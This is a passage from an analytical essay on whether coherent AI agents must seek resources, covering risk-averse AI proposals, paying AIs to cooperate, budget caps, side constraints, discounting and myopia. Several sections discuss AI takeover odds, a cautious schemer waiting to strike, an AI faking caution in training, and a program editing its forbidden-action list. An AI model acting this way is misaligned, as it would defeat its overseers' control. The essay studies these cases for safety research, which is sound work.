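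Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the acquisitive agents to win, but for a different reason. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes the argument about adding up preferences as a simplification. Their underlying view is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing it a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They predict that training a system to hold back would produce only a superficial fix, which would not last as the system reflected and modified itself. They also think companies would not want to try, because tenacious agents are more profitable. These claims about what training produces and what companies will pay for may be true, but they don't follow from the absence of waste. The supplement supports the claim about planning with a general lesson from past research rather than a specific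 experiment.

### Wanting more, but not at any risk

The second meaning of "insatiable" matters because most ways for a machine to gain great power would involve a gamble. Suppose an agent can either keep 100 units or try for 1,000,000 and end with nothing if it fails. If its utility is the number of units, it should gamble whenever its chance of success is above 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. If its utility is r/(r + 100), where r is the number of units, then 100 units are worth 0.5 and 1,000,000 are worth 0.9999, so it should gamble only if its chance is above about 0.5. No prize, however large, would lower that threshold below 0.5. Both agents maximise expected utility, prefer more to less and waste nothing, yet the second needs a chance of success about 5,000 times higher before it will gamble.

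Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill build a safety proposal on this difference in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They suggest training AI systems so that money, computing time and other resources have sharply diminishing value for them. Their main example is an AI whose utility from wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Suppose this AI wants something its makers didn't intend, such as paperclips, and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of successfully rebelling and taking over the universe. If it fails, it gets nothing. Its makers offer to pay it x dollars for cooperating, and it is 51 per cent sure that they will keep their word. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts later payments by 10 per cent a year,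 a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth the same to it. An AI that assigned the same probabilities but valued resources in proportion to their amount would need to be offered about 98 per cent of the universe.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that even a clever AI need not reason its way out of choosing $394 over the universe at nearly the same odds, though the choice seems foolish. The AI maximises expected utility, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. It also takes the same gambles however rich it is. If it dislikes each of a set of independent gambles, it dislikes the whole set too, so the prospect of facing many such choices gives it no reason to take more risk.

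They accept that their AI would still prefer more resources to fewer. They would rather it didn't, but they doubt that training can produce such an AI, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with resources and many training tasks reward getting them. Wanting little also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.01, the AI would value a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 at about 0.99 and a 51 per cent chance of a $394 wage at 0.51, so it would steal.

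Their AI is also satiable only in gains, since its utility can never exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If it cares about paperclips, counts red ones as losses and starts from nothing, 2,000 red ones would lower its utility to about −485 million. Such an agent has a strong reason to prevent disasters, which might lead it to seek control. Thornley and MacAskill argue that it would value softening a disaster almost as much as preventing one. They suppose a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which only a successful rebellion would remove. A rebellion with even odds leaves a 10 per cent chance. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51 per cent chance of being paid and can use the money to soften the disaster. That leaves a 9.8 per cent chance of a disaster it can't soften, so it cooperates. The margin is small, and the same reasoning would favour rebellion if the AI were more confident of winning than of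 being paid.

One commenter on the proposal objected that an AI that avoids gambles might wait to attempt a takeover until it was almost sure of success, whereas a bolder one might try early, fail, and give everyone a clear warning. Thornley replied that a bold AI would try only if it had some real chance, so people would be risking a successful takeover to get the warning, and that they could instead pay a cautious AI to reveal its true goals. The commenter still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from such a deal, and added that a cautious schemer might be too cautious to accept any deal. Another commenter objected that payment can buy work only as good as people are able to check. Thornley suggested paying later, once people can judge the work.

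The most serious doubt is whether the caution would last. Developers can train a system on gambles over a few hundred dollars but not on a real chance to take over the world, and a system with other goals might fake caution during training. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge both problems and cite early experiments in which the caution that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to very high stakes. All of these objections are about whether anyone can build the proposed AI and whether building it would help, not about whether it would be coherent.

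### Satisfying cheap wants

People can more easily give an agent what it wants if its goals take few resources to satisfy. Shulman (2010) made an early proposal based on this idea in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He suggested that if nobody could make robustly safe AI, developers might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands took few resources to meet, and by credibly promising to narrow the gap between what such a system would get by cooperating and what it could win by aggression.

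Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, applies the idea of satiable goals to current training methods. Mallen compares such preferences to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person as long as people can eat without stealing. An AI might similarly want a high score for its work, as a side effect of training on scores. Developers could grant the score using almost no resources, and could even use it to compute a model update that they never deploy. The danger arises when developers withhold the score, because deceiving them then becomes the AI's best way to get it.

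In his procedure, developers first look for a reward that the AI values exactly as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever it wants most among the things that take few resources to provide. They then give it that reward after every task, unless they catch it undermining their control, and perhaps add a small bonus for good work. If all the AI's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy, it should not attempt a takeover unless it thinks its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will deliver the reward. If it is 90 per cent confident, the threshold is about 89 per cent.

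Satisfying an AI's modest wants works least well when it also has an ambitious want that it has not revealed. Mallen imagines an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the easy ones, the ambitious ones direct nearly everything it does, though it still has a reward to lose if they catch it. A regime that feeds people who hate it has a similar problem, since they then have time to organise a rebellion. The same reasoning applies to the growing wish, and the remedy, if there is one, is to find out whether the ambitious want exists. Wants that are easy to satisfy can also be hard to tell from ambitious ones. For example, an AI may want a high score for its own sake, or because high scores will shape its successors.

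Mallen acknowledges other difficulties. An AI may overestimate its chances or not believe the promise. It may try less hard once it is content, and training it to try harder might make it discontented again. When he tried the idea on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. He doesn't expect the method to restrain systems vastly more powerful than people. But the method rests on a point that the alarming inferences leave out, which is that a coherent agent with modest wants will accept a good offer that an incoherent one might turn down.

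### A goal that covers one room

An agent's goal can also be narrow in scope. Consider a heating controller whose utility is 1 if one particular room stays between 18 and 22 degrees tonight, and 0 otherwise. It gives no weight to the corridor, the street or other planets. It has 100 units of stored energy, and the room needs 60. If nothing can go wrong, it uses 60, scores 1 and wastes nothing. Making it more efficient would not make it care about the corridor, because avoiding waste changes how an agent pursues its goal, not what the goal covers. So a coherent agent need not care about outcomes that are wide in scope.

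The controller may still have reason to act outside the room. Suppose instead that it has no stored energy, and that a storm has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing down the power line that feeds the room. Trimming the trees along the line, 30 kilometres away, would remove the danger. This is worth up to 0.01 to the controller, the same as a precaution inside the room that had the same effect. The controller doesn't care about the trees, but it has no preference for nearby means over distant ones.

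A narrow goal therefore gives an agent a reason to act far away when something distant threatens the local outcome, the agent can do something about it, and the resources it would use and the risks it would take matter less to its goal than the threat does. Good local protection weakens this reason. If a battery in the room cuts the danger from the power line to 1 in 10,000, trimming the trees can reduce the danger by at most that amount, so the controller should stay at home if the trip carries even a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it switched off.

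Time can restore the reason. Suppose some distant event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ruining the room. For tonight, the danger is about 1 in 365 million. If the controller wants the room to stay warm for a million years, the chance that the event happens at least once is about 63 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that wants to defend one thing until the end of time, and so gathers matter and builds defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Its goal covers a single object, and it is the endless future that brings in the aliens. Bostrom's agent that takes resources from the rest of the cosmos to protect one small region also needs either a long horizon or a grave threat nearer in time. (An agent with a short horizon has its own peculiarities, which come later.)

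The greatest threat to a narrow goal may be close at hand. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the person sleeping in the room will open the window tonight and let the temperature fall below 18 degrees. If the controller can lock the window, it has five times as much reason to do that as it had to trim the trees.

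## Constructed agents with budget caps and side constraints

The heating controller would lock the window because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Its designer could add a limit, such as a cap on energy use or a rule against touching the window. One objection is that a resource-coherent agent would treat such a limit as waste and remove it. That depends on what the limit covers and whether the agent's goal includes it.

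### Caps on holding, spending and influence

Suppose a village council tries to restrain the farmer who divides 100 litres of water between beans and tomatoes by forbidding him to hold more than 100 litres at a time. He can refill his tank after each watering, so the cap doesn't limit how much he uses in a season. He can also store extra water in his brother's tank, or sell it and keep the money.

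If the council instead limits his use to 100 litres a season, including any water he uses to get more, he loses his reason to prime the pump. Priming takes 10 litres and he may not use the 15 it brings up, so he would have only 90 left for the crops and his harvest would fall from 223.6 to 212.1. Having another litre of water would no longer increase his harvest, but raising the cap by a litre would add about 1.12. He may also want more of the things the cap doesn't cover, such as mulch to keep the soil moist.

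Persuading the council to divert a river takes hardly any water, so neither cap would stop him from doing it. Stopping him would require a cap on influence, and the council would have to decide how to measure influence and what baseline to compare it with, such as how the village would have been if he had done nothing.

Engineers can enforce a budget cap mechanically. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a controller that tracks its remaining budget and blocks every action that would exceed it. Doing nothing is always possible and uses none of the budget, so the controller never goes over. The same method can't guarantee that a vehicle won't crash, that a patient's blood sugar won't fall too low, or that an agent's influence will stay under a cap, because those outcomes depend on chance events after the controller has acted.

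The council could also forbid one kind of act, such as drawing water from the neighbour's well, no matter how much the farmer would gain. Philosophers call this a side constraint, a limit on what an agent may do that is not traded off against its goal.

### Being efficient with fewer options

With the well ruled out, the farmer still has 100 litres and the same two crops, so he should divide the water as before. In general, an agent under a fixed rule wastes nothing if it picks the best option the rule permits. The rule may lower the best result the agent can get, but it doesn't change how the remaining options compare with each other.

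An agent can still waste resources under a fixed cap if it doesn't plan for the cap. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and costs, and must keep its total spending within its allowance at every round. If the allowance grows by 1 each round, the learner must save up before choosing an option that costs 3. A learner that plans only for the final total, and relies on a separate check to block choices that would exceed its current allowance, tends to stay close to its limit and may then have to skip many rounds. In simulations, it could do worse than a learner that considered the running limit when choosing.

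A budget has a different effect when exhausting it ends the agent's run. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose user leaves when a running total of satisfaction reaches zero. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of adding 10 and a 10 per cent chance of subtracting 20. A very detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of adding 10 and a 5 per cent chance of subtracting 100. The moderate answer adds more on average, 7 against 4.5. But if the total stands at 10 and only one answer remains, the assistant can't lose more than 10. With losses capped at 10, the moderate answer is worth 8 to the assistant and the detailed one 9, so it gives the detailed one.

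The assistant wastes nothing by its own standards. The user bears the rest of the loss, and raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant would still lose only 10. When its total is low and a long conversation lies ahead, its best policy is instead to ask for more detail, which is certain to add 1, and build up a reserve before risking a proper answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model is simple, with one resource and known odds, but it shows that a budget meant to restrain an agent can give it a reason to accumulate more of the resource, if running out would mean losing a long future.

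### A limit that holds on average

Limits on expected spending cause a more serious kind of waste. Suppose an agent may spend at most 1 in expectation. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent can spend 2 to get a benefit of 10. If it lands tails, spending 2 gets a benefit of only 1. The best plan is to spend only after heads. Its expected spending is ½ × 2 = 1, and its expected benefit is ½ × 10 = 5.

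Now suppose the agent applies the limit afresh once the coin has landed. After heads, spending 2 for certain would break the limit, so the best it can do is to spend with probability ½. After tails it does the same, since a benefit of 1 is better than nothing and the limit allows it. Its expected benefit is

½ × (½ × 10) + ½ × (½ × 1) = 2.75,

and its expected cost is still 1. By the standard of its original plan, it has thrown away 2.25 and saved nothing.

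Researchers study such limits in constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The constrained version has several reward functions, one for the agent to maximise and others that restrict what it may do, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Moshe Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that when the restriction is on an average, the only optimal plan may stop being optimal partway through.

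*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example of an agent whose expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent. The agent has an even chance of landing somewhere that pays nothing and puts it in a bad state 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise it chooses between $10 a step, with few bad states, and $20 a step, with bad states 10 per cent of the time. When it plans from the start, the $20 option brings the average to 15 per cent, so it must plan to take $10. If it instead solves the problem afresh when it reaches the choice, the $20 option is within the limit.

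In each case, the agent's ranking of its options depends on what would have happened if chance had gone the other way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that this violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Independence requires that an agent that prefers one option to another still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with any third option. With a limit of 1 on expected cost, the coin agent prefers a free benefit of 1 to paying 2 for a benefit of 10, which would exceed the limit. But suppose it gets its choice only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise gets nothing. The expected cost of choosing to pay 2 for 10 is then 1, which is within the limit, so the agent prefers that option.

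Some limits produce waste even if the agent keeps to its plan. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a decision-maker who must keep the variance of total cost, a measure of how far it tends to stray from its average, below 25. Under one policy, the total cost is 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the variance is exactly 25. Under the other, the decision-maker deliberately adds a cost of 10 after early good luck, so the total is always 20. Only the second policy satisfies the limit, although it never costs less than the first and half the time costs twice as much.

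### Carrying the allowance forward, or pricing it

One repair is for the agent to track how much of its limit remains. Before the coin lands, it divides its allowance between the two cases, 2 for heads and 0 for tails, which averages 1. After heads it may then spend 2 for certain, and after tails nothing, so it has no reason to depart from its plan. Chong and colleagues prove that, under conditions they state, adjusting the limit in this way keeps an optimal plan optimal in every later state it can reach. In Haviv's example, the adjusted limit at the choice is 5 per cent instead of 12.5, so taking $10 is still right.

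Chow and Pavone carry forward a limit on risk in the same way. For limits on averages, *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) suggests that the running allowance is the least an agent must add to its description of its situation to plan step by step.

The other repair is to subtract a fixed penalty λ for every unit the agent spends. The agent should then spend after heads if 10 − 2λ is positive and refuse after tails if 1 − 2λ is negative, so any λ between 0.5 and 5 gives the best plan. These bounds are the shadow prices of the allowance on either side of 1, because raising a limit that is below 1 adds 5 per unit, while raising it beyond 1 adds only 0.5. The agent is now an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a penalty on spending, so it doesn't need to remember the limit or how much of it remains.

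*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) proves, under stated conditions, that a problem with an expected budget has the same solution as one with a suitable fixed price. But a fixed price doesn't cap total spending. An agent that pays 1 per unit of cost will spend 2,000 if it meets a thousand opportunities like heads. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) makes the related point that a constant price is optimal for an average budget, but a separate check is needed to stop the agent overspending on any one run. In the coin example, a strict cap of 1 on actual spending would rule out both purchases and leave the agent with nothing. That isn't waste, because no permitted option does better, but the agent gives up a lot to be certain of staying within the cap.

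Carrying the allowance forward has its own drawback, which Chong and colleagues illustrate with a lottery. A man wants at most a 30 per cent chance of going broke before he retires. If he doesn't win the lottery, which is almost certain, he can live so that his chance is 20 per cent, leaving 10 points unused. If his chance of winning is 1 in 100, the adjusted limit after a win is 1,020 per cent. A limit above 100 per cent rules nothing out, so his best plan is to squander everything if he wins.

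The same arithmetic applies to an agent that may take at most one unit from others on average. It could comply by taking a million units in a one-in-a-million situation and nothing otherwise. An agent can satisfy this kind of limit without waste, but the limit doesn't prevent rare, enormous grabs for resources.

Haviv preferred limits that must hold however chance turns out. Such a limit would stop the lottery winner, but no plan meets it in Haviv's own example, because the agent can't avoid the unlucky branch with its 20 per cent of bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences of the agent's own decisions. Once at the choice, the agent would face the 12.5 per cent limit there and could take the $20. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also uses separate limits, capping the chance of overspending for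 each budget an agent might be given, so the agent can't offset overspending on rare budgets by being careful on common ones.

### When the limit is not part of the goal

So far the agents have accepted their limits. Suppose instead that the farmer cares only about his harvest, and the council has locked the neighbour's well. He can trade 5 litres of water for a key and get another 100 from the well. That would leave him with 195 litres and raise the value of his harvest from 223.6 to about 312. If he runs no risk, leaving the lock alone is wasteful by the strict definition. The objection therefore holds for him, and the value to him of being allowed one more litre measures how much he would give up to loosen the rule.

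A limit can also be built into an agent's software without being part of its goal or the outside world. For example, a program might rule out every action on a forbidden list before comparing the rest. If its goal gives no weight to the reasons for the list, a forbidden action may serve that goal better than any permitted one. The program will never choose that action itself, but if it plans well enough, it may edit the list or ask another program to act, unless those actions are also forbidden.

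The rule can instead be part of the farmer's goal, so that his utility is the value of his harvest minus 1,000 for each time he draws water from the well. Taking 100 litres would give him 316.2 − 1,000 = −683.8, so he leaves the well alone. He would also refuse a pill that removed this penalty from his goal, because he foresees that he would then take the water, and he judges that future by the goal he has now. Omohundro argues similarly that a chess robot would resist learning checkers, but here the resistance to changing goals preserves the constraint.

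However, the exact wording of the rule matters. If only drawing the water himself counts against him, he can send his nephew and lose nothing, just as a program penalized only for its own effort could hand its work to a tireless helper. If instead he loses 1,000 whenever anyone draws water from the well without permission, he has a reason to acquire fences and guards, and the resources to trade for them. Suppose thieves would come three times this season, and he could keep them out by trading 20 litres for a fence. His harvest would fall from 223.6 to 200, but he would avoid a loss of 3,000. He would also steal from the well once himself if that were the only way to prevent the three thefts.

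The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that other people's rights are side constraints on what one may do, and contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people should minimise the total number of violations, even by committing some. He acknowledged that his view looks odd, since someone who cares about a right might be expected to want as few violations as possible. His answer drew on Kant's idea that people are ends and not merely means.

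A decision theorist can represent Nozick's view as a preference if descriptions of outcomes include who did what. The farmer then ranks a season in which he steals once and nobody else steals below one in which he doesn't steal and others steal three times. His neighbour's ranking would treat the neighbour's own acts as special in the same way. James Dreier argued in 1993 that moral theories with such duties can be represented this way, and other philosophers have since developed or disputed the idea.

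The representation shows that an agent can respect a side constraint and waste nothing. It doesn't make such agents any more likely, since the same method would also represent Shah's twitching robot.

An agent may have no reason to preserve even a rule about its own acts. Suppose that each day the farmer cares only about not stealing that day. He can then take the pill this evening, which will make him steal tomorrow, without breaking any rule he cares about tonight. To have a reason to keep the rule, he must also care about his later acts and anything else he sets in motion. That last category is vague, since it might include selling his nephew a bucket. A designer would have to settle what it covers before claiming that an agent had no reason to work around its constraint.

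### Lexical priority

A big enough harvest would still outweigh the farmer's penalty of 1,000. A constraint that no gain can outweigh needs lexical priority. As in alphabetical order, the agent compares two options on the most important consideration first and looks at the next only if they tie.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a precise version. It assumes one unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe option. These preferences violate continuity, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which requires that some mixture of the best and worst outcomes be exactly as good as a middling one. If the other three conditions hold, and continuity holds among the safe options, the agent behaves as though it had two utilities. It first maximises the probability of safety and then, among options that tie, the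 expected utility of the safe outcomes.

Lexical agents avoid the coin agent's problem because they satisfy independence, which limits on averages violate. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite model that discounts later rewards, such an agent has a plan that is optimal from every state and never requires it to randomise. The agent doesn't have to keep track of an allowance, and it won't later want to abandon its plan. Lexical preferences are therefore a counterexample to the idea that an agent must be willing to trade any one thing it values for enough of another to avoid this kind of waste.

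Whether a lexical agent seeks resources depends on what it ranks first. If it ranks obeying a rule first, and doing nothing always carries exactly zero risk of breaking that rule, many safe options may tie, and the agent can choose among them by its other goals. But if it ranks an outcome in the world first, such as the well never running dry, more resources may always make that outcome slightly more likely. The agent that bought certainty in units of ten stopped at about 94 units once it gave a little weight to avoiding depriving others. If that concern came second in a lexical order, the agent would never stop. Giving a safe outcome absolute priority can therefore lead an agent to acquire more resources than an ordinary trade-off would.

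Ignoring small differences in risk is an obvious remedy, but it can make an agent's choices cycle. Suppose an agent treats risks within 1 percentage point as equal and then picks the larger reward. Option A has no risk and a reward of 1, B has a risk of 0.8 per cent and a reward of 2, and C has a risk of 1.6 per cent and a reward of 3. The agent swaps A for B and B for C, but then swaps C back for A, because C is more than a point riskier. If it will pay a penny for each swap, it can be drained of money. Measuring every risk from the safest option available at the start would stop the cycle, but only if the agent remembers that starting point, much as the coin agent has to remember its allowance. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a related problem for absolute moral prohibitions in 2006. A rule that permits acts whose risk is below some threshold may permit each of two acts but not both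 together.

Designers can also approximate lexical priority with large but finite weights. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference to humans, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above a task reward, with wide gaps between the weights. He also bounds the task reward, because without a ceiling, a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed penalty. If success at the task is worth at most 1 and a breach carries a penalty of 1,000, success can't make up for a guaranteed breach, but the agent would still accept a breach risk below 1 in 1,000 if it would otherwise be sure to fail the task.

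## Constructed agents with short horizons, and money pumps across time

The heating controller cares about one room on one night, so its goal is narrow in both time and space. An agent's time horizon is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about extend, and many people expect a resource-coherent agent to have a long one. One money pump works on certain impatient agents, but this does not show that a long horizon is required, because the pump works by exploiting changes of mind, and an agent can be extremely impatient without ever changing its mind.

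### Two ways to discount the future

Economists describe impatience with a discount function, which gives the weight an agent puts on an outcome at each delay. An exponential discounter multiplies an outcome's value by the same number between 0 and 1, its discount factor, for every period of delay. With a factor of 0.5 a day, it values $100 tomorrow at $50 and $100 in ten days at about 10 cents. With a factor of 0.99 a day, it values the $100 in ten days at about $90.

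A hyperbolic discounter's weights on future payments fall steeply at first and more slowly later. In a common version, an agent values an amount A received after t days at A/(1 + t), so it values $100 tomorrow at $50 and $100 in ten days at about $9.09. Delaying a payment from today to tomorrow halves its value, but delaying it from day 10 to day 11 reduces its value by only a twelfth.

### A pump across dates

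Suppose this hyperbolic discounter will receive $100 on day 10. On day 0, a trader offers to replace the payment with $130 on day 12, for a fee of 50 cents. The agent values the original payment at 100/11, or about $9.09, and the new one at 130/13, or $10, so it pays the fee.

On day 10, the $130 is only two days away, and the agent values it at 130/3, or about $43.33. The trader now offers to switch the agent back to $100 immediately, for a $20 charge. The agent accepts, because $80 is more than $43.33. It ends with $80 on day 10 and has already paid 50 cents. If it had refused both offers, it would have had $100 on day 10, which is better by the standards it had on day 0 and by those it had on day 10.

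The agent's preference reverses between day 4 and day 5. On day 4, it values the later payment at $14.44 and the earlier one at $14.29, but on day 5 it values the later payment at $16.25 and the earlier one at $16.67.

The trader can't do this to an agent that halves value each day. On day 0, that agent values $100 on day 10 at about 10 cents and $130 on day 12 at about 3 cents, so it won't pay to switch. On day 10, it values them at $100 and $32.50. The ratio between the two values is the same on every day in between, so the agent never wants to reverse its choice. Yet it gives day 12 only 1/4096 of the weight it gives today, about 315 times less than the hyperbolic discounter, which gives day 12 a weight of 1/13.

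A patient exponential discounter is safe too. With a daily factor of 0.99, it always values $130 about 1.27 times as much as $100 two days earlier, so it takes the $130 and keeps it. An agent with a factor above about 0.877 waits for the $130, one with a lower factor takes the $100, and neither changes its mind later.

### Delays and dates

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the economist Robert Strotz worked out why a constant factor has this effect. He imagined someone who plans how to use up a stock of goods over time and keeps reconsidering the plan, though nothing unexpected happens, and asked when that person would keep confirming the original plan.

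His answer takes a few lines if time comes in days. Let D(n) be the weight an agent gives to an outcome n days away, with D(0) = 1. On day 0, the agent compares day 5 with day 6 using the ratio D(6)/D(5). On day 5, it compares the same two days using D(1)/D(0). If these ratios must agree for every pair of neighbouring days, then D(n + 1)/D(n) has to be the same number δ for every n, and so

D(n) = δⁿ.

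This is exponential discounting, and any value of δ satisfies the condition.

The condition applies only to weights that depend on how far away an outcome is. Strotz noted that people may also care about the calendar date. If he looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the weight he gives to that day need not change as it approaches. An agent that assigns weights to fixed dates can use any pattern of weights without changing its mind. The heating controller, which gives tonight a weight of 1 and everything afterwards a weight of 0, is therefore consistent.

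An agent whose time window moves with it can lose money through its own trades. Suppose an agent always cares equally about the next seven days and not at all about anything later, and will receive $100 on day 10. On day 0, it swaps this payment for $1 on day 6. On day 5, when day 10 is inside its window, it swaps the $1 for $40 on day 10. It has given up $60 for nothing. The controller's horizon is even shorter, but it avoids this loss because its deadline is fixed.

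Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that people often run together:

- Preferences are stationary if, on any one day, an agent's ranking of two dated payments depends only on the amounts and on the gap between the dates.
- They are time-invariant if the agent treats a given delay in the same way whatever today's date is.
- They are time-consistent if its ranking of two dated payments stays the same as time passes.

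Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The hyperbolic discounter is time-invariant but not stationary, so it can't be time-consistent. The heating controller is time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

Researchers usually look for hyperbolic discounting by questioning people on a single day, but the answers don't show whether someone can be exploited over time. Suppose someone prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away. The philosopher Craig Callender points out in *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* (2023) that nobody can exploit her so long as she still wants to wait when the year is up. Halevy asked students to choose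 between earlier and later payments, and asked them again four or five weeks later. More than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences, meaning that delaying both payments equally didn't change their choice. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so their inconsistency had some other source.

Halevy mentions risk as one reason an agent's preferences can be consistent but non-stationary. Suppose an agent doesn't discount the future but worries that its debtor will go bankrupt. If the daily risk is constant at r, the chance that the debtor survives t days is e^(−rt). The agent doesn't know r, but if it gives each possible r a weight of e^(−r), the average chance of survival is 1/(1 + t). On day 0 it therefore makes the same choices as the hyperbolic discounter and prefers $130 on day 12.

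But if the debtor is still solvent on day 10, the chance that it survives two more days is (1/13)/(1/11) = 11/13. The agent now values the $130 at $110 and still prefers it to $100, because ten days without a bankruptcy are evidence that the risk is low. Two agents can therefore give identical answers on day 0 even though a trader can pump only one of them.

### Foresight and self-binding

The trader's scheme also fails if the hyperbolic discounter can predict its own behaviour. On day 0, it would foresee that switching leads to $80 on day 10, which it values at $7.27 before the fee. It values its original payment at $9.09, so it would refuse to switch.

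Competition can protect an agent that lacks this foresight. Laibson and Yariv (2007) argue in *Safety in Markets* that it protects even consumers with inconsistent preferences, whom a monopolist could have exploited. In the example, rival traders would undercut the 50-cent fee and the $20 charge until both were close to zero, leaving the agent with nearly $100. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) allowed for transaction costs and concluded that money pumps were then plausible only against people who mispredict their own behaviour.

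Foresight gives less protection to someone with circular preferences, like the pizza eater. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump for agents who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and who reason backwards from the last choice they will face. The pizza eater's preferences conflict at a single moment, whereas the hyperbolic discounter has a clear ranking on each day.

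But foresight doesn't get the hyperbolic discounter the $130 it wants on day 0. Strotz described two strategies for someone in this position. One is consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out, which here means keeping the $100. The other is precommitment, or preventing one's later self from departing from the plan. By its day-0 standards, the agent gains 91 cents if it exchanges $100 on day 10 for $130 on day 12, so it would pay up to that much for an exchange it could never undo.

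Strotz thought people often bound themselves in advance. They joined savings schemes with poor returns, and he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, though he could have used the interest. He believed uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities kept people from binding themselves more, because it made them value keeping their options open.

Even with foresight, an inconsistent agent may pay for things that a consistent one would never buy. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter starts with the claim to $130 on day 12 and knows that on day 10 a trader will offer it $80 for the claim and it will accept. On day 0, it values the claim at $10 and the later $80 at $7.27, so it would pay the trader up to $2.73 not to make the offer. An exponential discounter would not pay for this, because it never expects to make a choice that it now disapproves of.

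### Agents that care only about the present episode

In AI research, an episode is one run of a task, after which the agent's score is settled and a new run begins. According to LessWrong's *Myopia*, a perfectly myopic AI would optimise only for its current query or task and not try to influence later outcomes. Some safety researchers hope to build such systems, because an AI that doesn't care what happens after its task has less reason to make long-term plans against its makers.

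Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general definition of myopia. Let fₙ(i) be the weight an agent gives reward i when making decision n. He calls the weights myopic if no single f(i) can replace fₙ(i) for every decision, which means the agent's objective depends on which decision it is making. In the extreme case, which he calls absolute myopia, the agent counts only the current decision's reward, so fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise.

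Under Demski's definition, the hyperbolic discounter is myopic, but the agent that halves a reward's value for each day of delay is not. At decision n, that agent gives reward i a weight of 0.5^(i − n), which equals 2^n × 0.5^i. The factor 2^n is the same for every reward, so it doesn't affect any choice, and the agent could use the weights 0.5^i at every decision. An agent can therefore be very short-sighted without being myopic in Demski's sense.

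*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode's reward presses it every time. Over ten episodes, it gains 10 from its ten presses and loses 90 from the first nine, for a total of −80, because the penalty for the tenth press falls in the eleventh episode. If it had never pressed the button, its total would have been 0. Yet in each episode, pressing gives the higher reward for that episode. In the fifth, for example, the agent receives the −10 from its fourth press whatever it does, so its reward is −9 if it presses and −10 if it doesn't.

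### One agent or several?

This looks like a money pump, but whether the agent has been wasteful depends partly on whether we count it as one agent or ten.

If it is one agent, the simple case against it is that the same program acts in every episode and ends up with 80 less total reward than it could have had. If the rewards were dollars in one person's bank account, and he wanted the largest possible balance, pressing the button would be as clear a mistake as Alice's trades.

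Waste is much harder to find if there are ten agents and each wants only its own reward. The first gets +1 by pressing and would do worse if it didn't press. The second then suffers the penalty, so the best it can get is −9, by pressing, and the same is true of each later agent. So no other pattern of presses is better for one agent without being worse for another.

The result would be different if the first agent could take 2 from the second agent's reward instead of pressing the button. The first agent would be better off by 1, and the second by 8, than if the first pressed the button. Ignoring that option would be wasteful even if there were ten agents.

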